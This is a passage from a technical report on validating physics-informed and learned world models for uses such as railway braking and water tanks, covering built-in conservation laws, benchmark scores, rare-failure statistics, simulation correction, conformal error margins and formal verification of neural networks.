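A neural network's architecture can enforce conservation laws. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2021) tested this on networks trained to imitate the small-scale movement of heat and moisture in a climate model. Building in the laws enforced them to within the computer's rounding error without degrading performance, and it reduced errors in the outputs that the laws affected most.

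NeuralGCM is stronger evidence because it competes with mature forecasting systems. Kochkov and colleagues found it competitive with purely learned models for forecasts of one to ten days, and with ECMWF's ensemble of physics-based forecasts for one to fifteen days. It also reproduced the balance between wind and pressure more accurately than GraphCast. But its physical structure did not make it reliable everywhere. Of 37 simulations meant to run for 40 years, 22 remained stable to the end, and the model does not extrapolate to climates substantially different from today's.

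The generated images were less accurate when Peper and colleagues applied their fourth principle and divided the picture among three small generators. On Cart Pole, the average squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.052. On Lunar Lander, it rose from 0.19 to 0.31, and the similarity between generated and real images fell from 0.87 to 0.63, where 1 means identical. Peper and colleagues call the quality comparable, which is fair for Cart Pole, where the similarity barely changed, but hard to accept for Lunar Lander. The divided model was also much smaller, with 78% fewer parameters on Lunar Lander, and it received the exact physical states, while the baseline used its own latent numbers. The test therefore can't separate the effect of dividing the picture from the effect of shrinking the network. It also didn't include the formal verification that the smaller generators are supposed to make possible.

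Building a physical law into a model can also make its predictions worse if the law fits the system badly. Hamiltonian neural networks conserve energy because they learn an energy function and derive all motion from it. They had outperformed ordinary networks on pendulums and similar systems. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) found that most of this advantage came from predicting acceleration directly and using simpler coordinates, rather than from conserving energy. Models with the energy constraint relaxed did as well or better on systems that conserve energy, and far better on systems that don't. Most infrastructure is in the second group, since trains brake, pipes have friction and power lines heat up.

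The orbit experiments showed that a less general rule can outperform a more general one on the kind of data a model was trained on. A buyer comparing a structured model with a black box should therefore also test both in conditions that neither was trained on, where correct physics helps most and errors in the physics are most likely to show.

### When the label is right and the forecast is wrong

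In the two-tank example, suppose each tank contains 20 cubic metres of water and B overflows at 32. The utility replaces the pump with one that moves 1.25 cubic metres a minute, but the hard-constrained model, trained on the old pump, still predicts 0.985 a minute. Its predictions conserve water exactly, yet it forecasts an overflow in a little over 12 minutes when B will overflow in under 10. The operator needs to know how fast the water moves, and conservation fixes only the total volume.

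In a hybrid model, the learned part can hide a mistake in the known part. Suppose an engineer building a model of the original single tank enters its base area as 12 square metres when it is really 10. An inflow of half a cubic metre a minute raises the level by 5 centimetres a minute, but the equation gives only 4.2. Training teaches the network to add the missing 0.8, and the forecasts come out right. An inspector might mistake that correction for some subtle effect of the inflow. If someone later corrects the area, the network keeps adding 0.8 centimetres and the forecasts get worse until the developers retrain it.

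Named latent variables have a similar weakness. Training ties the variable called "speed" to real speed only on the labelled examples. If those examples only show trains by day, the variable may represent something else at night. The forecast may also not depend on this variable, as with the tank level stored twice. In the baseline that Peper and colleagues used, the unlabelled variables could hold a second estimate of speed, which the dynamics model could use instead. Removing the unlabelled variables prevents this, but the model then loses any information the engineers forgot to name, such as the train's weight.

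If a latent variable is labelled as train speed, the operator can at least check the label. A trackside radar can measure the speed of every passing train, and the operator can compare those measurements with the latent values. A growing gap would show that the label no longer fits. The comparison cannot show whether the forecast uses the variable, so an auditor still needs to change its value and see whether the forecast changes.

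## Testing predictions against measurements

A railway that uses a camera-based world model to predict where braking trains will stop can check the predictions by measuring where the trains stop. Engineers who simulate aircraft, dams and reactors call their standard practice for such comparisons verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be off. In *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins*, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2024) apply the practice to digital twins. They want developers to build all three parts into a twin from the start and continue them in service, since the twin keeps changing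 as new data arrive.

### From intended use to domain of validity

Validation starts from the decision that the model will support. An engineer can test whether a model correctly warns the signaller, while a train is still braking, that the train will stop past a red signal on a particular line, but "predict train movements" is too vague to test. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* argues that the duty to validate should depend on the intended use, not the type of model, and that validation must come before use because a flawed model can mislead other systems unnoticed.

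How accurate the model has to be depends on its use. Suppose a junction lies 60 metres beyond the signal, and the railway reserves 10 of those metres for surveying errors. A forecast that puts the stopping point more than 50 metres short of where the train actually stops could miss a collision. The same error in the other direction would only cause a false alarm, so the railway can set a looser limit for it. The railway should set both limits before it sees any results, or it may choose limits that the model happens to meet.

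The railway then needs measurements that the developers did not use to build the model, such as stopping positions from a trackside radar. Holding back data from whole trains or whole weeks for testing works better than splitting the frames of one film at random. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would not make the test independent.

Measurements have errors of their own. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a way to account for them in its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), and the arithmetic works for other simulators too. Let $S$ be the simulated value and $D$ the measured one. The comparison error and its uncertainty are

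$$E = S - D, \qquad u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

where the three terms under the root come from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. The error of the model itself then probably lies within $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$.

Suppose a physics-based simulator predicts that a train at 30 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, will stop in 450 metres. The train actually takes 474 metres, so $E$ is −24 metres. The engineers know the braking rate to within 3% and the speed to within 1%, which together make the prediction uncertain by about 16 metres. The radar has an uncertainty of 5 metres and the numerical solution 1 metre, so the combined uncertainty $u_{\text{val}}$ is 17 metres. The simulator therefore probably underestimates the stopping distance by between 7 and 41 metres. This is within the 50-metre limit, but the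 result applies only to this train at this speed. ASME leaves conclusions about untested conditions to engineering judgement.

The railway should therefore test the model where it is most likely to fail and where failure would be worst, such as with the heaviest trains, at the highest speeds, on wet rails and in darkness. It should also test combinations of these conditions, because a model may be accurate on wet rails by day and on dry rails at night but not on wet rails at night. The railway can then write down the model's domain of validity. If only 12 of 400 test trains braked on wet rails at night, a cautious engineer would exclude wet nights from that domain.

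Some models also predict their own uncertainty, and the railway has to test that too. The predicted ranges can be right overall but too narrow in some conditions. Suppose each range should have a 90% chance of containing the true stopping point, and 900 of 1,000 test stops fall within their ranges. If that total is made up of 840 of the 900 stops on dry rails but only 60 of the 100 on wet rails, the ranges are far too narrow for wet rails.

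### Where a learned model breaks the procedure

Verification means much less for a learned model because engineers have no governing equations to check the program against. They can still confirm that the installed software runs the trained network correctly, but the network itself may have learned a bad rule.

The ASME budget also changes for a camera-based model, because the braking rate is no longer an input. In the train example, the budget's largest entry came from the braking rate, which an engineer entered and could vary to see the effect. With a camera-based model, the uncertainty about the brakes remains, but it shows up only as unexplained scatter between trains, so the railway needs more trains to estimate it.

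Learned models are also harder to judge in untested conditions. An engineer who knows that stopping distance grows with the square of speed can use tests at 60 and 100 kilometres an hour to estimate the distance at 80. A learned model may interpolate just as smoothly, but the engineer has no equation to guarantee it.

A customer may also be unable to tell whether the test data were new to the model. A supplier that trained on web video may have included the test footage. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a physics benchmark, guards against this by publishing the videos of its main test set without the answers.

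Retraining weakens earlier evidence the most because it can change the network's response to any input. The earlier test results then describe only the previous version. The railway can reuse its test footage and measurements on the new version, but if the supplier tunes each version until it passes the same tests, the tests gradually become training data.

An operator may not know that a model has changed. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 several times on the same prompts from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real experiments. Sora 2 scored 42.8 out of 100 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and an average of 12.7 over four runs in April 2026. The October score comes from a single run, and the researchers do not identify the cause of the drop. A buyer who approved the product in October would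 have relied on a score that the December test did not reproduce.

### Why average one-step accuracy misleads

Developers often report how well a model predicts the next step, averaged over a test set. For a safety decision this can be almost meaningless. Suppose a camera takes 25 frames a second, and a crude model assumes that a train always keeps its present speed until the next frame. If the train is really braking at 1 metre per second squared, each one-step prediction is off by

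$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0008 \text{ metres},$$

which is less than a millimetre. Now start the same model with a train at 20 metres per second and let it run for the 20 seconds that the train takes to stop. It predicts that the train will travel 400 metres, but the train stops after 200. The one-step test missed the error because each new frame gave the model the correct speed again.

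Averaging can hide a failure even when the test uses the right time horizon. Suppose one model predicts 9,990 of 10,000 stopping points to within 5 metres and misses the other ten by 300 metres. Its average error is at most 5.3 metres. Another model is off by 8 metres every time. The first model has the lower average error, but only the second always stays within the railway's 50-metre limit.

A more useful report would give the share of forecasts whose error exceeds the limit when the signaller has to decide, separately for each direction of error and each condition in the domain of validity. It would also count missed warnings and false alarms. Even these figures would not be enough to establish whether the system is safe, because Wang and colleagues point out that things can also go wrong after the forecast.

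### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, engineers give the model a recorded history and the actions that operators took, then compare its forecast with the rest of the record. The test is easy to run and repeat, and the model cannot cause harm during it. In a closed-loop test, a controller acts on the model's predictions, and the result of each action becomes part of the model's next input.

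The two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose the water tank model overestimates the flow through the valve by 10%. With the valve half open, an open-loop forecast for the next hour will be off by 30 centimetres. In closed loop, a new sensor reading corrects the starting level every minute, so the error never exceeds half a centimetre.

A closed loop can also make model errors more dangerous. In the engineers' records, the operators may have kept the water well below 3.10 metres. A planner set to keep the tank as full as possible might hold it at 3.14 metres, where the model has hardly any data and a small error would cause an overflow. No open-loop test on those records would have covered that situation.

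In a closed-loop test, the controller runs either the real plant or a simulator. The real plant gives the best evidence, but a serious mistake there could hurt someone, so developers usually start in a simulator. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes Think2Drive, a driving system that plans with a learned model and was the first to complete all 39 scenarios of a test in CARLA, a separate driving simulator. Because CARLA does not share Think2Drive's learned model, the test can expose that model's errors, but not those involving effects that CARLA leaves out. This limit is one reason vehicle regulators have credibility rules for simulators.

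A railway operator can move towards real closed-loop use in stages. It could first run the model on live footage without showing the forecasts to the signaller. This is still an open-loop test, but it covers current trains and weather and exposes problems such as late or missing frames. Next, the signaller could see the forecasts while the existing protection remained in control. The forecasts can then affect the outcomes being recorded. If the signaller responds to a warning and the train stops in time, an engineer cannot easily tell whether the warning was correct.

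### Benchmarks of physical realism

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) built Physics-IQ, a benchmark for comparing video models, from films of 66 real scenarios, such as falling dominoes with a rubber duck blocking the chain. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds of a video or only the last frame of those three seconds, usually with a text description, and generates the remaining five seconds.

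Four measures compare the generated video with the real one. Three concern where, when and how much movement occurs, and the fourth compares the pixels. To compare where movement occurs, a program marks the areas that move in each video and divides their overlap by their combined area. If the real movement covers 80 grid squares, the generated movement covers 60, and they share 40, the result is 40/100, or 0.40. Two takes of the same real experiment reach only about 0.68, because no two splashes or collisions are identical. Motamed and colleagues therefore scale the final score so that a second real take would get 100.

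The best of the eight models they tested scored 29.5. The original Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were the hardest for another AI model to tell from real ones. Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new camera angle, which the benchmark penalises. The researchers found no significant correlation between how realistic the videos looked and how physically accurate they were, but with only eight models they could have missed a moderate one. In one failure, a burning match was about to go out in a glass of water, but Runway Gen 3 generated a candle that caught fire from the match.

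Rädsch and colleagues later found that the benchmark itself had measurement errors. Of its 198 test videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. A description might leave out how fast a ball was rolling, so that even a person could not have predicted the result. After the researchers corrected these faults and changed the scoring to give every video equal weight, the ranking of six models changed considerably. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Its score also fell the most when they removed the unrelated movement, so part of its lead had nothing to do with physics.

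IntPhys 2, like the original IntPhys, tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. Bordes and colleagues made 1,416 computer-generated videos with more realistic scenes than the original's. Each scene has two possible and two impossible versions, arranged so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other. Chatbots that accept video must say whether the events are plausible. For predictive models, the researchers measure prediction error, or "surprise", which they expect to be larger when something impossible happens. V-JEPA, an earlier version of V-JEPA 2, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys but only 54.7% on the new held-out videos, where guessing would give 50%.

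A benchmark that treats a model's prediction error as surprise at an impossible event may be measuring something else. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 with a simulated ball that falls towards either a solid platform or a hole. The ball can stop on the platform or fall through the hole, but it cannot stop over the hole or fall through the platform. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so the error depended on the ball's motion and not on whether the event was possible. A single alarm threshold, set using separate scenes, wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every normal stop on the platform. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on possible and impossible events, was 53.9%.

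In other clips, changing the colours throughout lowered the error. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) raises a related objection to existing tests. Most of these tests add up the model's surprise over large parts of the picture, so researchers cannot tell whether it reacted to the violation or to something else in the scene.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) bases its results on physical quantities measured in generated videos rather than on surprise scores. It tests eight models on 1,280 videos and goes beyond mechanics, the focus of most direct physical tests. Developers have meanwhile made progress on Physics-IQ, though the scores for *Cosmos 3* and for the models in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) come from the models' own developers.

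| Benchmark | Best score | Source of the score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ, original, from three seconds of video | 59.7, or 63.4 with the best of several attempts | *Cosmos 3* | A second real take scores 100 |
| Physics-IQ, original, from one frame | 43.8, or 48.9 with the best of several attempts | *Cosmos 3* | A second real take scores 100 |
| Physics-IQ Verified, from video | 45.1 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* | A second real take scores 100 |
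| Physics-IQ Verified, from one frame | 43.6 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* | Best of six models in the June 2026 audit: about 35 |
| World Models' Last Exam | 57.8 out of 100 | Gao and colleagues | Eight models tested |
| IntPhys 2, held-out videos | 56.4% (V-JEPA 2, 2025) | Bordes and colleagues | People 92.4%, guessing 50% |

The best-of-several results use the generated video that an automatic score ranks as most plausible. The IntPhys 2 figure is from 2025, and newer models may do better.

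Baraldi and colleagues review world models for driving and robotics, and sort faults in the models' output into categories that they call pathologies. For driving, they used three specialised driving models and two general video generators to generate scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. A sixth model generated 100 scenes of a robot handling objects. The researchers judge generated scenes and generated control commands by separate criteria, since a scene can look wrong without leading to a dangerous command. The categories can help developers decide what to fix and testers decide what to look for. The rate of faults in generated clips is a poor guide to how often a vehicle would crash, because that also depends on the traffic, the planner and the brakes.

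The railway couldn't tell from any of these scores whether it can use a model. A model that generates a train stopping 100 metres too late on the correct track could still score fairly well on where movement occurs. Zhang and colleagues found no existing benchmark adequate for safety-critical use. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop common methods, and the agencies for each sector to define the relevant operating conditions. They think existing safety regimes should keep requiring rigorous field tests until then. They also want someone other than the developer to choose the test conditions.

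### How many trials a rare failure takes

Field tests run into a problem of their own when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the largest $p$ that fits the record at 95% confidence satisfies

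$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 stops without a missed warning, the railway can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than about one in 100. For the 12 trains on wet rails at night, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, even if the model got all 12 right. One failure in $n$ stops raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

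The same reasoning applies to failures per hour, with hours in place of trials. Aviation engineers often work with a limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would still take 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate very low failure rates in conventional software. They also considered running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, but that works only if the programs fail independently, and proving independence at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to a set of world models trained on the same data.

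Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record tells someone who has no other evidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a system with $t$ failure-free hours will survive another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

If the only evidence is 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only one in two. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record for a very similar system, can justify more confidence. Such evidence is harder to get for an opaque model that the supplier keeps retraining.

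*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a driverless fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

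Testers can learn faster by counting more frequent events, such as minor collisions or stops that ended less than 10 metres from the junction. They then have to assume that the rate of these events rises and falls with the rate of serious ones, which may not be true for a new kind of system. The calculations also assume that the trials resemble future use. Three hundred stops in July are weak evidence of how the system will perform in November. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again at zero whenever the supplier retrains the model.

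### Counting failures in simulation

A computer can run millions of simulated trials overnight, so simulation seems to solve the problem. Importance sampling reduces the work further by making rare conditions common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of a set of conditions $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability used in the simulation, the estimated failure rate after $n$ runs is

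$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[x_i \text{ leads to failure}]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a simulated train overruns the junction only when the rails are icy and the brakes respond late, each of which happens independently once in 1,000 trips, so the failure rate is one in a million. A tester instead simulates each condition in half of the runs, so about a quarter of them fail. The tester weights each failure by $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four millionths, and the average over all runs is again about one in a million. A thousand such runs give the failure rate to within about 5%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 300 million runs for the same precision.

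An estimate from importance sampling depends on knowing how often the rare conditions occur. If ice is ten times as common as assumed, the true rate is ten times as high as estimated. Importance sampling can also miss a cause of failure that the tester did not think to make more common. The estimate can then look very precise, because the missing failures do not appear in the sample.

Even a perfect estimate describes only the simulator, and small errors in the simulator can matter enormously when failures are rare. Let $\delta$ again be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to wrong next states in one step. Imagine the real system and the simulator running side by side from the same state under the same controller. It is possible to match up their random outcomes so that the two part ways with a probability of at most $\delta$ at each step. Over $H$ steps, the chance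 that they ever part is at most $H\delta$. If they never do, either both fail or neither does, so

$$|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{sim}}| \le H\delta.$$

With $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01. If the simulated failure rate is one in a million, the real rate could still be about 1%, which is 10,000 times as high.

Suppose the simulator is perfect except that it leaves out a brake fault that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step and always causes an overrun. Over 100 steps, the fault occurs in just under 1% of trips. Running the simulator a billion times would precisely confirm its overrun rate of one in a million but never produce the fault. In another simulator with the same $\delta$, the errors might affect only the clouds and the simulated rate would be right, so $\delta$ alone does not distinguish the two.

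Improving the simulator does not remove the need for real data. Suppose an engineer trusts a simulated failure rate of one in a million and wants to show that the real rate is at most about two in a million. Then $H\delta$ can be at most one in a million, so for trips of 100 steps, $\delta$ can be at most $10^{-8}$. Even if every discrepancy were immediately visible, by the rule of three the engineer would have to observe 300 million real steps without a discrepancy, which is 3 million complete trips. Testing directly for a failure rate of one in a million also takes 3 million trips.

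Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. If a simulated train overruns whenever the rails are icy and the brakes respond late, engineers can recreate those conditions on a test track. Even without knowing the exact failure rate, they can decide that the controller should brake earlier on ice.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

When failures are not too rare, a few real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. The engineers first recreate each real trial in the simulator, so that they have pairs of results for the same conditions. They then add the average difference within the pairs to the average of a large simulated sample:

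$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_j - s_j).$$

Here $s$ is 1 if a simulated trial fails and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is defined the same way for a real trial. If both sets of trials are representative of real use, the simulator's errors cancel out on average, however inaccurate it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*.

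Suppose 3% of 10,000 simulated stops end in an overrun. In 100 paired trials, six real trains overrun, and the simulator predicts two of those and no others. Its overrun rate in these trials is 4 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 3% plus 4 points, or 7%. The real trials alone would have given 6%, but the simulated rate was 2% in these trials and 3% overall, which suggests that these 100 were slightly easier than average. The standard error falls from about 2.4 percentage points to 2.0. Without the simulator, the railway would have needed about 146 real trials to get the same precision.

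The number of real trials the railway saves depends on how often the simulator and reality agree on individual trials. If the simulator gets the overall failure rate right but predicts failures for the wrong trains, it could make the estimate worse than the real trials alone, unless the engineers give the simulated results less weight. Badithela and colleagues (2025) used the method to test robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, and reported that it saved 20–25% of the real trials. That is useful for a robotics laboratory, but testing for a rare failure would require cutting the number of real trials by a factor of thousands.

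The correction comes from a limited number of real trials. If simulation and reality agree in all 100 pairs, the estimated correction is zero, but they could still disagree in up to 3% of future trials. Even with a simulated failure rate of one in a million, the railway could then claim only that the real rate is below about 3%.

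## Error bounds, formal verification and runtime safeguards

A measured failure rate describes many forecasts together, but a signaller watching one train as it brakes needs to know how far off the forecast for that train could be. Statistical methods can put an error margin around that forecast. For some networks, engineers can prove that the output stays within limits for a range of inputs. They can also install a simple backup controller that takes over near a dangerous limit. None of these methods requires understanding how the network reaches its predictions.

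### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next forecast. The railway starts with calibration cases, which are trains that played no part in building or tuning the model. It measures where each train stopped and records how many metres past the forecast point that was, with a negative number if the train stopped short. It then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and picks one as the margin.

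Suppose there are 99 calibration trains and the railway accepts a miss rate of 5%. The next train will bring the number of errors to 100. If that train is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. That is the same as saying that it doesn't exceed the 95th smallest calibration error. If the 95th smallest is 38 metres, the signaller adds 38 metres to each forecast and expects at most one train in 20 to stop beyond the result. In general, with $M$ calibration errors and an accepted miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error in place

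$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a miss rate of 0.1%, 99 errors are too few, because the formula asks for the 100th. The railway would need at least 999, and with exactly 999 the margin would be the largest error of all.

This argument holds for any model, whether a neural network or a person guessing. A less accurate model gets a wider margin. If the margin were 70 metres, the railway would know that the forecasts were too inaccurate for a junction where it can tolerate only 50.

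A rollout contains many predictions. If each of 100 steps has a 5% chance of exceeding its margin, at least one probably will. The railway can instead record the largest error in each train's rollout and sort those errors to set a margin that covers the whole rollout with 95% probability. Each train still counts as one case, however many frames the camera took.

The 5% miss rate is an average over all trains, so the margin can be too small for wet rails, as a model's own uncertainty ranges can. The railway can calibrate wet rails separately, but it needs at least 19 wet-rail trains to guarantee a 5% miss rate. With only 12 trains on wet rails at night, as in the earlier example, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is one in 13, or about 8%. The 5% is also an average over the calibration sets that the railway might have drawn. The margin from any one set of 99 errors typically covers between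 about 93% and 97% of trains.

The argument fails if the new train differs from the calibration trains. Errors in November, for example, may be larger than those collected in July. A planner causes the same problem in any season, because its search favors actions whose results the model overestimates. Margins calibrated on the operators' past actions can therefore be too narrow for the actions the planner chooses.

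### Predicting danger from camera images

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applied conformal prediction to three systems controlled using camera images. A simulated racing car had to stay on its track, a simulated cart had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car had to stay in the right-hand lane. A network used the latest images to predict whether the system would be safe a set number of frames later. Some versions used a world model to forecast the future and a separate evaluator to judge whether it was safe, while others predicted safety directly from the images.

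Yes-or-no verdicts were unreliable at long range. The world-model version with the best overall score on the racing car classified 18% of the unsafe cases as safe at 60 frames ahead, and 36% at 180. The researchers therefore had the networks predict a probability of safety and put a margin around it. They divided held-out predictions into bins, drew many random samples from each bin, and compared the average predicted probability in each sample with the share of cases that were actually safe. They then sorted these differences to set a margin for each bin, with a miss rate of 5%.

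| System | Share of test errors within the margin | Average margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 96.2% | 9.2 |
| Cart and pole | 96.1% | 4.1 |
| Small physical car | 98.5% | 6.3 |

A prediction that the racing car has an 80% chance of staying on the track thus becomes a range of roughly 71% to 89%. Mao and colleagues make clear that the range applies to the average of a group of situations. It would be correct for 100 situations if 80 were certain to end well and 20 to end in a crash, but a driver in one of them couldn't use it to work out which kind it was.

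The theorem is also limited to further random samples from the same stored bins, which a computer can draw without any new driving. The results on separate test data are better evidence for new drives. However, the plotted ones come from a version that predicts only 18 frames ahead and does not forecast intermediate states, so they provide little evidence about long rollouts.

The experiments also show that a safety check can fail on unfamiliar input. The image evaluator passed 0.4% of unsafe scenes as safe on normal images of the racing track, but 53% on distorted images produced by the forecasting model. Adjusting the evaluator during use to give consistent answers for altered copies of the same image cut this to 7%. Mao and colleagues expect the conformal ranges to widen when the car itself gets into an unfamiliar situation. But each bin's margin is fixed in advance, so a wrong prediction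 made with high confidence would get the same margin as other confident predictions.

### Proving a property for every input

While conformal prediction allows some misses, formal verification aims to rule out any violation of a stated property within a stated region of inputs. It checks the whole region at once instead of testing individual points.

Suppose a tank has a spillway that carries off any inflow above 1 cubic metre a minute, and a tiny network has learned to predict the net inflow $y$ from the total inflow $x$:

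$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. An engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 for any inflow between 0 and 2. Testing a thousand inflows would leave the values between them untested.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same inflow. Splitting the inflow range into pieces gives tighter bounds. For inflows from 0 to 1, the second term is zero and $y$ is at most 1. From 1 to 1.5, $y$ is at most 1.5 − 0, and from 1.5 to 2 it is at most 2 − 0.5. The three pieces cover every inflow, so $y$ never exceeds 1.5, which proves the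 property.

Linear bound propagation keeps $x$ in the formula. Since $\max(0, x-1)$ is never less than $x - 1$, the net inflow is at most $x - (x - 1) = 1$ over the whole range, a tighter bound that requires no splitting. In larger networks these linear bounds are not exact, so the software splits the cases it can't yet prove and tries again. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine linear bounds with splitting. Another approach treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, zero or not, and uses a solver to search the combinations. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, so the solver has to rule out large groups at a time.

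The classic test case for neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to choose its turn advisories from five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a solver called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

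### How far verification reaches

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The video generator LTX-2 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest network in the track.

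A proof about a large network can still be of little use, because it may cover only a tiny range of inputs. Nobody can write a formula for every picture that shows a red signal, so verifiers of image networks usually prove that small changes to one picture don't change the network's answer. In one set of problems, the change is a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Even proofs about such small changes can take a long time. When the organisers of another set ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds for each, it ran out of time on about 5% of them.

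Some researchers describe a wider range of images by putting an image generator in front of the controller network. For an aircraft taxiing by camera, the generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings into an image, which the controller uses to steer. A verifier can then treat the generator and controller as one network with four inputs. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs within set limits, but it doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens if the generator cannot produce them.

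Properties of predictive models are easier to state when the inputs are sensor readings. Collins Aerospace, which wants evidence that certification authorities could accept, contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. Verifiers check, for example, that the prediction stays within an expected range for certain readings, or that it changes only a little when the readings are slightly off. The second check doesn't test accuracy, so a network could pass it and still overestimate the life of every component.

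The verifier can also be wrong. A claimed violation is easy to check by running the network on the offending input, but there is no such test for a claimed proof. In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. Rounding is another difficulty, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic while computers run it with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like tools to output proofs that other software can check.

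### Following every possible rollout

Verifying a rollout takes more than a proof about one step. Reachability analysis follows a set of states from step to step, starting with every state consistent with the sensor readings. At each step, it computes a set that contains every possible next state. If none of the sets includes a water level above the brim, no rollout of the model from those starting states overflows.

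The sets usually widen from step to step. Some of this widening is real. If the inflow could raise the level by anything from 4 to 6 centimetres a minute, ten minutes add 20 centimetres of uncertainty. The rest comes from the calculation. Suppose a controller halves any deviation $d$ from the target level each minute:

$$d' = d - 0.5\,d$$

In one minute, a deviation of up to 1 centimetre either way shrinks to at most half a centimetre. But a calculation that treats the two $d$ terms as independent adds that half centimetre to the original 1 centimetre, so its range grows by a factor of 1.5 each minute. After ten minutes, the true deviation is at most a hundredth of a millimetre, while the calculated range extends to 58 centimetres on either side, which might lead an engineer to reject a safe controller.

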